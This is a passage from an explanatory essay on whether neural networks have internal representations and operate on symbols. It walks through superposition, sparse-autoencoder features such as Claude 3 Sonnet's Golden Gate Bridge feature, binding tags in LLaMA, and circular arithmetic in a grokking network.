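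Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that such fragmentation is the default, because networks can fit their data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and little pushes training to unify it once the predictions are good enough. This fits the experiment on addition, where the network found the general rule only when the researchers penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

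### The two papers compared

| Question | Beckmann and colleagues | Beckmann and Queloz |
|---|---|---|
| Does a network have internal representations? | Not "for itself", though some regions have particular roles | Yes, features that the model uses in making its predictions |
| Can researchers break its activity down? | Not into operations on symbols | Partly, into features and circuits, alongside many cruder mechanisms |
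| What is a concept? | A process that reuses past experience | In a model, a feature that connects different appearances of a thing |
| Does a network have a model of its world? | Researchers say so because of cognitivist assumptions | Othello-GPT has one, with limits |
| What should we compare a network with? | Experience described from the first person | Human understanding as philosophers of knowledge describe it |

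The papers disagree about representation. The earlier one accepts that a region of a network can have a role but denies that the network operates on internal representations. In the later one, having the right role is a large part of what makes a feature a representation.

New evidence explains some of this change, since most of the experiments that Beckmann and Queloz discuss postdate the first paper. But the standard changed too. By 2023, researchers were already removing units from networks to see what those units did. Beckmann and colleagues knew this and discounted the results because the units might also have other roles. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a neuron can help represent dozens or hundreds of features, and they look for features in directions across many neurons and ask what those features do.

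Beckmann and Queloz disagree less with the 2023 paper about symbols. They don't call features symbols, and they say that features overlap and that many don't match any human concept. They also warn that the tools for finding features may pick up statistical artefacts. A defender of the 2023 paper could therefore accept much of their evidence and still deny that networks compute with symbols that each encode exactly one property.

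Beckmann and Queloz say that a feature is encoded in weights that dispose the model to respond in certain ways, and that a model learns a distinction only if it helps with prediction. The earlier paper similarly describes training as forming habits suited to a task. Both papers use the inference from "cat" to "mammal" as an example of having a concept. The earlier one treats this inference as an ability, and the later one explains how connections between features might produce it. The papers differ more on memory. The earlier one emphasises that networks don't store their examples separately, while Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word.

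Beckmann and Queloz don't mention the 2023 paper in their later one, which Köstner and Hipólito didn't work on. Beckmann lists both papers on his website without saying that he has withdrawn the first. He also hasn't endorsed neuro-representationalism in print. He and Queloz don't claim that people perceive a model made by the brain, and their main examples of what networks represent are a bridge and the squares of a board game, not photons or wavelengths.

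## Whether parts of a network stand for things (2020–2026)

A symbol has to be separable from the rest of a network's state, and it has to stand for one thing. Single units are separable, but they often respond to more than one thing. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues studied a network that classified photographs and found units that responded to curves at a particular angle, but also one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Since then they have mostly looked for representations in patterns across many units. There are endlessly many patterns, and a long enough search will find some that correlate with almost anything, so researchers need criteria for telling a representation from a coincidence.

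### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- the pattern carries information about the property
- the network uses that information to perform its task
- the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong

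Her first example is an imagined mistake by BERT, a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher can first train a probe to read each word's part of speech from BERT's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information. The researcher can then remove only what the probe reads from the activations. If BERT's judgements get worse, BERT was using the information. Finally, the researcher can change the activations for "waltzes" so that they indicate a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, a misrepresentation probably caused the mistake.

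Carrying information is the easiest of the three criteria to meet. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines it as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half of a model's inputs mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the uncertainty about whether the next one does is 1 bit. If a unit is active for 90 per cent of the inputs that mention the bridge and silent for 90 per cent of the others, knowing whether it is active reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The unit therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information. But mutual information is symmetrical, so the input carries just as much information about the unit, and nobody would say that the bridge represents the unit.

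Yetman therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances change slightly, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and the ink available at the printer's. It represents only the streets to a traveller who uses it to get around, because the traveller doesn't use the information about the ink. Yetman considers the conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether all are necessary.

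He leaves out Harding's third criterion because someone with an accurate map can still get lost by holding it upside down, and someone with a map that is right only about the highways can do very well on the highways. These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but not that a representation might be incapable of error. The second even depends on a map that is wrong about most of the city. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls the criterion redundant, but only for beliefs, which by its standards should be accurate, coherent and uniform as well as used. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is not a belief in this sense, because it doesn't amount to a claim about the bridge that could be true.

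### The look-up table

The main rival to representational explanations is the view that a language model merely stores pairs of inputs and outputs. Yetman replies that a table can return only what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13. Othello-GPT still suggested legal moves in games whose openings were missing from its training data, so it can't have been looking up whole games.

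Yetman's other case is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from other parts. The right name was among the model's three best guesses 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but similar colours still had similar codes. The model scored 36 per cent on these new pairings, which it can hardly have memorised. Its accuracy was low both before and after the rotation, but a model that relied on remembered pairs should have done much worse after it.

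A defender of the look-up table can say that the table is fuzzy. For example, a program that translates "kitten" as *chaton* might give the same translation for the unfamiliar word "kitty", because the two words share the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that the program is then comparing inputs with stored representations. That is fair, but these are representations of spelling, and the program would presumably give a similar translation for "kitchen". Even if a network must have representations of some kind, it takes further evidence to show that they represent real things such as cats.

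### Representations without an engineer

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito object that the patterns researchers find may represent things only to the researchers. The use criterion partly answers this objection, because later layers can depend on a pattern that nobody has interpreted. But Harding lets the researcher choose the task and what counts as doing it well, so someone outside the network could still be setting the standard for whether the pattern is right or wrong.

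Two accounts try to find that standard in the network's history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière start from cells in the visual cortex. Natural selection preserved these cells because their firing carries information about edges. That history gives them the function of detecting edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error, whether or not anyone notices. Training also preserves some of a network's internal states because of what they do, which gives those states functions that the engineers didn't choose, even though they chose the loss function.

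Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether relations inside a network can represent relations outside it by matching them, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Such matches are easy to find. The activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams requires, first, that the rest of the system be sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in hue between neurons would fail this condition, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the match has to explain why the system succeeds at its task, which rules out the match with the asteroids.

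What counts as success depends on how engineers trained the model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, and right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks that a model trained only to predict text has the second task. For many chatbots, people also rate the answers for qualities such as honesty, and engineers use the ratings in further training. Williams and *The Vector Grounding Problem* both give this as a reason to think that such models can have the function of getting facts right.

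This matters because a language model might represent only words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. It could produce a sensible message about coconuts without having anything in mind that stands for a coconut. Williams replies that a model might calculate the likeliest text by way of the facts, but it might also rely only on which words go together. He suggests an experiment to find out:

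1. Pick a case where the facts and the word statistics differ. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".
2. Adjust the model's activations so that they match the facts more closely, and measure how much its performance improves.
3. Adjust them instead to match the word statistics more closely, and measure again.
4. The adjustment that helps more shows which match the model relies on.

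Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) did about half of this. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the models clearly less accurate about which country a city is in. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't make the corresponding changes for word statistics. They also scored the answers against the facts, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

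Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that the connection that matters is to things in the world, rather than to other words or a database. But Cojocariu is not convinced by the appeal to history, and maintains that the grounding problem is still unsolved.

### Features as directions

If single units don't stand for single things, directions in a layer's activations might. The state of a layer with two units can be drawn as a point on paper, with one unit's activation measured across and the other's upwards. A direction is an arrow on that paper, and the distance the state extends along the arrow measures how strongly the feature is present. The arithmetic is the same for a layer with thousands of units. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features this way. Researchers use the word "feature" both for the direction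 and for what it represents. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping the two apart, as philosophers do with a representation's vehicle and its content.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues explained how a network can have more features than units. They trained very small networks to squeeze several features into fewer units and then recover them. When the features were rarely present together, the networks gave them directions that overlapped slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

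Suppose two units have to represent three features: "bridge", "San Francisco" and "rain". The best arrangement is to put their directions at 120 degrees to each other:

- bridge: (1, 0)
- San Francisco: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only "bridge" is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "bridge" is 1, but the readings for "San Francisco" and "rain" are both −0.5 instead of 0. These false readings are called interference. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them, leaving 1, 0 and 0.

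| What is present | Activations | Readings for bridge, San Francisco, rain | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| bridge and San Francisco | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| bridge, and San Francisco at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, the next layer still detects both, but at half strength. A weak feature can disappear next to a strong one, and when all three are present they cancel out. So superposition only works if few features are present at a time. With five directions in the plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and each feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' readings. The next layer then has to subtract about 0.31 from every reading before it discards the negative ones, which lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.69.

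Large networks have much more room for features. In a layer with 10,000 units, two random directions typically interfere by only about 0.01. If 300 features are present at full strength, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about 0.17, still far below 1. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has units, as long as each input involves only a small fraction of them.

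Superposition makes it even harder than Smolensky's tensor products did to say that a term in a sum is a separate part of the network. Smolensky could recover every term exactly, but this isn't possible when three features are directions in a plane. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could mean that "bridge" and "San Francisco" are both present, or that "rain" has a strength of −1. The first interpretation is correct only because features are never negative, a rule the next layer enforces by discarding negative readings.

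### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike the designer of the bridge example, researchers studying a trained network don't know its directions in advance. The most widely used tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to describe the first network's activations.

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations of one layer at every word or word fragment.
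2. For each recorded set of activations, the autoencoder computes a long list of strengths, usually many times longer than the number of units in the layer. It replaces negative strengths with zero.
3. Each place in the list has its own direction. The autoencoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds them all up, to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can.
4. Training reduces two things together: the error in the rebuilt activations, and a penalty that in the standard version is proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes the autoencoder use only a few directions for each input, which is why it is called sparse.
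5. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each direction has a high strength, and give it a label.

The set of directions is called a dictionary. The researchers decide how many directions it contains and how heavy to make the penalty. But the autoencoder receives no information about bridges or cities, so any match with a human concept comes from the model's activations, or from the text that produced them. The method also assumes that the activations are sums of a few directions, and it will describe them that way even if the model doesn't use them that way.

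### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on a layer halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

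One feature in the largest dictionary was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether by description or by name in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. A feature that tracked only certain words would not do this, so the result partially answers the octopus argument. But photographs are inputs too, so it doesn't fully settle whether the model represents the bridge or only material about the bridge.

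To measure how specific the feature was, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how relevant each text was to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. At lower strengths, the feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Unlike a word on a page, the feature has intermediate strengths, so it stands for a single thing only if we count its strong activations and treat the weak ones as something like "reminiscent of the Golden Gate Bridge".

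Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When they asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables, instead of answering, as it had before, that it was an artificial intelligence without a body. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

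The intervention shows that the feature can control what the model says, and that its effect fits its label. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversation, where it never normally reaches ten times its maximum. A feature could have a large effect at that strength and almost none at its usual one. Switching features off is a better test of what they ordinarily do. Templeton and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The features that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, included ones for California and Los Angeles, which the question did not mention.

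The remaining criterion is the possibility of error. The model was wrong to call itself a bridge, but the experimenters had caused that mistake, and an error that arises without tampering is more convincing. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found units in their image model CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, including one for Spider-Man, much like the cell for Halle Berry in the human brain. When they then stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. If a state in CLIP has the function of indicating iPods, it misrepresented the apple.

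Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet were less concrete than the bridge. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a feature for transit infrastructure. In 2025 Julius Tarng and colleagues reported a feature for eyes that responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to lines of computer code that draw an eye. These features are good evidence that a network can connect very different appearances of the same thing. But people chose the labels after looking at examples, and "transit infrastructure" might not be exactly what the network tracks.

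### Dictionaries of different sizes

Templeton and colleagues found that a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be unexpected if the directions were the network's own units, because larger dictionaries should then eventually stop finding new ones.

The bridge example shows how the method can cause splitting. When "bridge" and "San Francisco" are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with only the three original directions has to use two of them at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. With room for a fourth direction, it can add (0.5, 0.87) and rebuild the same activations with a single strength of 1. This halves the penalty without increasing the error. The dictionary now has an entry that looks like "the Golden Gate Bridge",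 although the network has only "bridge" and "San Francisco".

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested for this in real models. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing something. Others could replace features it already had. They then trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that these were often sums of simpler directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Leask and colleagues concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the entries in large ones are not basic, so no size gives the correct list of units. They suggested choosing a size to suit the task or looking for the units in some other way.

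Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for researchers who assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. A coarse dictionary might likewise be better for controlling a model's output and a fine one for understanding its mistakes.

That is a sensible policy for explanation, but it doesn't support the symbol claim. When a machine has the word "John" on its tape, its rules operate on "John" as a unit, and a researcher who divided it into "Jo" and "hn" would be wrong about how the machine works. If the choice between "Einstein" and "scientist plus Germany plus famous" depends only on the researcher's purpose, nothing in the network makes one of them the symbol. To show otherwise, someone would have to find that later layers respond to the Einstein direction in a way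 that can't be predicted from its three components taken separately.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They had a language model describe the texts that activated each feature, then automatically scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other texts. By this measure, features from the random models were about as interpretable as those from trained ones, across model sizes and layers.

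This can happen because a random network still gives different activations to different words and similar activations to similar inputs. Only a few topics and words occur at a time in text, and an autoencoder can pick up that structure even after the network has scrambled it. The features from random models also seemed simpler, with more of them responding to a single word.

Heap and colleagues' result shows that a feature's interpretability is very little evidence of what a network has learned. By Harding's criteria, the random network's features carry information, but the network doesn't use it to perform any task, and no training has given the features a function. The interventions provide stronger evidence that the bridge feature is a representation. Most of the millions of features in a large dictionary have only a label and a list of examples, so the number of interpretable features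 can't be taken as the number of representations in the network.

### Curves and circles

Networks encode some information along more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The models used the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and when the researchers moved a model's internal state to a different point on the circle, its answer changed. A single direction could not represent this order, because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

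Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They found that the model tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would require too many dimensions. The model compares the count with the width of earlier lines by rotating one curve against another, which shows how many characters are left.

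A sparse autoencoder describes this curve as a series of features, each active for a range of counts that overlaps with the next, rather like the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each feature is interpretable, but someone who saw only the list might think the model had about ten separate symbols for parts of a line, when it has one continuous quantity. The count as a whole meets the conditions for a representation well, since the model clearly uses it and it stands for one thing, the number of characters so far. Because it varies continuously, it is more like the pointer of a gauge than a word.

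*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. It also separates two claims that earlier work often treated as one: that a network forms a representation from which a simple probe can read the feature, and that later stages use this representation. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues against looking for a single answer, because a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, just as a natural language contains both words and sentences.

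### Knowledge without a feature

Most researchers in this field now accept that networks represent some things as directions. A much stronger hypothesis is that everything a network does consists of operations on directions that each have a meaning a person could understand. If that were true, a large enough dictionary of these directions would describe the network completely, and safety researchers could check it for anything dangerous. The first two criteria of the symbol claim would also be nearly met.

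Feature splitting and curves count against this hypothesis. A more general objection is that a network could have many internal states that stand for nothing in its input or output, like the counter a program needs to repeat a step ten times. These states might be directions with a definite function, but nobody could label them by looking at the texts that activate them. To understand them, one would have to understand the procedure they belong to.

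A network may also know things without having any state that stands for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and accurate, but none of the program's instructions were about getting the queen out early. The tendency came from the combined effect of many other rules. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. He argued that some of it is unavoidable because a system has to carry out its most basic steps without looking up a rule, a point cognitivists had made in reply to Dreyfus.

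Defenders of the strong hypothesis can reply that the missing features exist but are hard to interpret, or that the dictionaries are still too small. The first reply is difficult to test, because if every failure to find a meaningful direction can be attributed to a meaning we don't understand, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything. It becomes testable if its defenders commit to features being single directions. Structures such as the circle of weekdays are then evidence against it, because they have a clear function and need two dimensions. Defenders can widen the definition of a feature to include circles and curves, but each widening makes features less like symbols.

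Some evidence supports the second reply. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Features for common topics tended to appear in small dictionaries and those for rarer topics only in large ones, so a larger dictionary might have included the remaining boroughs. Alternatively, the model might have produced their names without having a separate feature for each. Finding more features would not be enough to settle which explanation is right, since a large enough dictionary can have an entry for almost any group of similar inputs. Researchers would also have to switch off the new feature for, say, Lewisham, and check whether the model could no longer name that borough but could still name the others.

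## Whether networks operate on symbols by rules (2021–2026)

A feature that stood for Lewisham and nothing else would count as a symbol only if the network used it with the same content in "Lewisham is bigger than Greenwich" and "Greenwich is bigger than Lewisham", and processed both sentences by rules that depend on how their parts are arranged. Correct answers don't show that a network does this, because it can often produce them from which words tend to occur together. Researchers have therefore set tasks in which the arrangement matters more than the words, and then changed the internal states that seem to encode the arrangement.

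### A rule about nonsense words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models continue prompts such as "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe". The items are tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. In this prompt the first and third tokens of each example match, a pattern called ABA, so the answer is "ks". In an ABB prompt the second and third match, and the answer would be "ixe". Given two examples per prompt, Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 95 per cent correctly. Because the tokens were picked at random, the model could hardly have relied on associations between them.

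Llama is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one, scores how well they match, and copies a third list, the "value", mostly from the tokens with the best scores. The head can therefore find a token by one property and copy a different property from it.

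Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of head, which deal with the example in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* are in the early layers and act at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", such a head searches for a matching token and finds the first "iac". It copies that token's place in the example and leaves out which token it was. The result is a code for the variable A, and the second "ptest" gets the same code.
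2. *Symbolic induction heads* are in the middle layers and act at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last token of each complete example, find A both times, and predict A again.
3. *Retrieval heads* are in the late layers. They look for the token that currently goes with A in the unfinished example, and copy "ks" itself.

To test this, Yang and colleagues moved activations from one prompt to another. For example, the correct answer is "ks" both for the ABA prompt above and for an ABB prompt whose unfinished example is "ixe ks". If the symbol abstraction heads carried the word, moving their output from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If they carried the variable, the model should apply the ABB rule to "ks ixe" and shift towards "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The model did shift towards "ixe", and moving the output of the symbolic induction heads had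 the same effect. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two tokens swapped, and found that these heads carried the word.

Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to do as much damage. They tested 13 models and found similar mechanisms in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They rarely found symbol abstraction heads in the older GPT-2 models, which did badly at the task. Analogies between words or strings of letters produced the same three stages, though possibly with different heads.

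A symbol's code should be the same whichever word it stands for. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing the heads' outputs across many prompts. The outputs of the first two kinds of head mostly fell into two groups, one for A and one for B. They were also somewhat more alike when the token was the same, so the codes retain some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

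So the codes approximately meet the criterion of constant content. Their content is also unusual, because A stands for whatever came first in the example, as *x* in algebra stands for whatever number the problem assigns to it. The codes are good evidence that a network can follow a rule about variables, but they are not evidence about whether it has symbols for things outside the text.

### Where the mechanism comes from

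Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a network's architecture to guarantee that it would treat related thoughts alike. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and found that the training data mattered much more than the architecture.

They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. For each new prompt, they subtracted one average, added the other, and checked whether the network gave the answer the opposite rule requires. They defined the flip rate as the share of prompts where it did.

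| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, 2 rules | close to 100% |

The networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules also answered new prompts correctly, so they must have done the task some other way. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had succeeded, the flip rate rose sharply.

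In another experiment, each token appeared only as A or only as B during training. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on similar prompts, with a flip rate near zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed, as expected if they had learned which tokens go with which role. Those with a larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed suited to symbols, such as the separation between what an attention head matches on and what it copies. The flip rates stayed high, and even a plain network without attention heads showed the same signs of a symbolic mechanism.

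This result is awkward for both sides of the old dispute. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee the kind of processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn believed thought requires. Training can produce it, but only if the data make easier methods unreliable.

The small networks also finished the task differently from Llama. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example along different sets of directions, one for each role. They rotated these sets for one rule but not for the other, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads. The rotation depends on the roles, not on the tokens that fill them, much like the fixed weights that swap the lover and the loved in Smolensky's scheme. It therefore meets the criterion about rules, even though nothing in it resembles looking up a variable.

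### Who lives where

A retrieval head can find "ks" only if the model has recorded that "ks" is the current A. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt investigated how models record such temporary links. They told models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in.

They found that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the activations for each person and each country. A person and a country that belong together get matching tags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France is (5, 2) and Thailand is (3, 6), and that the model adds (1, 0) to France and (0, 1) to Thailand. Their activations are then (6, 2) and (3, 7). Adding (−1, 1) to France's activations and (1, −1) to Thailand's gives (5, 3) and (4, 6), which swaps the tags but leaves the countries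 unchanged.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the real difference between tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then swapped tags in LLaMA 30B, an earlier model from Meta, and measured how often its answers still agreed with the prompt.

| What they changed | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
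| the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |
| the countries' activations, by a random vector of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Exchanging one set of tags made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging both sets restored the right answers, so the model's answers depend on which tags match.

Simple addition doesn't mix up the pairs here, because France and Thailand are at different places in the text, and each place has its own list of activations.

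The tags are also reusable. In a version with three people and three countries, where guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from another task. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 31 per cent for random vectors. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent. In one question-answering task, the model used a different method of binding.

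The tags vary continuously, unlike marks on a tape. Many mixtures of two working tags also work as tags, and the model confuses tags that are too close together. A computer's voltages also vary continuously, but its circuits push each one back to a clear 0 or 1. The confusions suggest that the model has no such mechanism for tags.

### Replacing activations with an equation

Smolensky is now one of the four authors of a paper that looks for tensor products in networks nobody designed to have them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a method called DISCOVER:

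1. They choose a hypothesis about the parts of the input. For a sentence, the parts might be its words, and their roles might be subject, verb and object.
2. They fit an equation that gives each word and each role its own vector, binds each word to its role, and adds up the results. The fit brings the equation's output as close as possible to the network's activations.
3. They replace the network's activations with the equation's output and see whether the network still gives the right answer.

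Their simplest networks reversed lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the equation preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the correct answers in each of ten networks. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did very badly, so the method cannot fit just any structure to a network.

McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks from arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. They replaced the activations for every token of the problem in every layer. With roles suited to the task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

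The researchers could also edit one part of a representation. The model should answer −14 to −2 + 3 × −4, but −34 if they replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the model. This type of edit worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model processed the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

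#### New combinations for whom?

The model might still store "scientist as subject" as a single item, separate from "scientist as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to examples in which certain words never appeared in certain roles, then tested it on those combinations. If the model stored each combination separately, the equation's predictions would be no better than chance, which is one in six for three words that could fill three places in any order. For larger numbers of unseen combinations, the equation was much more accurate than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

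This is good evidence that "scientist" makes the same contribution in different roles. But the combinations were new to the equation and not necessarily to GPT-OSS, whose training data must have included "scientist" in every part of a sentence. Networks often fail on combinations that were not in their training data. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen showed in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build structured representations only for combinations it was trained on.

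A direct test has to leave some combinations out of the network's training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) does this with seven operations on binary numbers, such as AND and XOR, which form 49 ordered pairs. A small transformer was trained on 48 of these pairs and tested on the remaining one. Its accuracy roughly halved when it didn't write out the result of the first operation before applying the second. This suggests that the network's ability to recombine operations depends partly on whether it can apply them one at a time.

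DISCOVER also provides more evidence about representations than about rules. Each term in the equation depends on one word or number and its role, so no term contains the product of 3 and −4. GPT-OSS still has to multiply them, and McCoy and colleagues leave the question of how later stages of a network process the structure to future work. Their results support the third symbol criterion directly and the fourth only indirectly.

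### Addition on a circle

An operation can also be general and exact without looking much like symbol manipulation. The best-understood case is the network that learned to add numbers that wrap around after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its method. The method is easier to follow with numbers that wrap around after 4, so that 3 + 4 = 2.

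The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. With five numbers, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. For 3 these are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95.

To add the angles, the network combines these four numbers by two formulas from school trigonometry:

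- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, or two steps. Wrapping needs no separate operation because 504 degrees and 144 degrees are the same point on the circle.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1. It repeats the calculation with faster rotations and adds up the scores. In this example, one faster rotation uses steps of 144 degrees.

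| Possible answer | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
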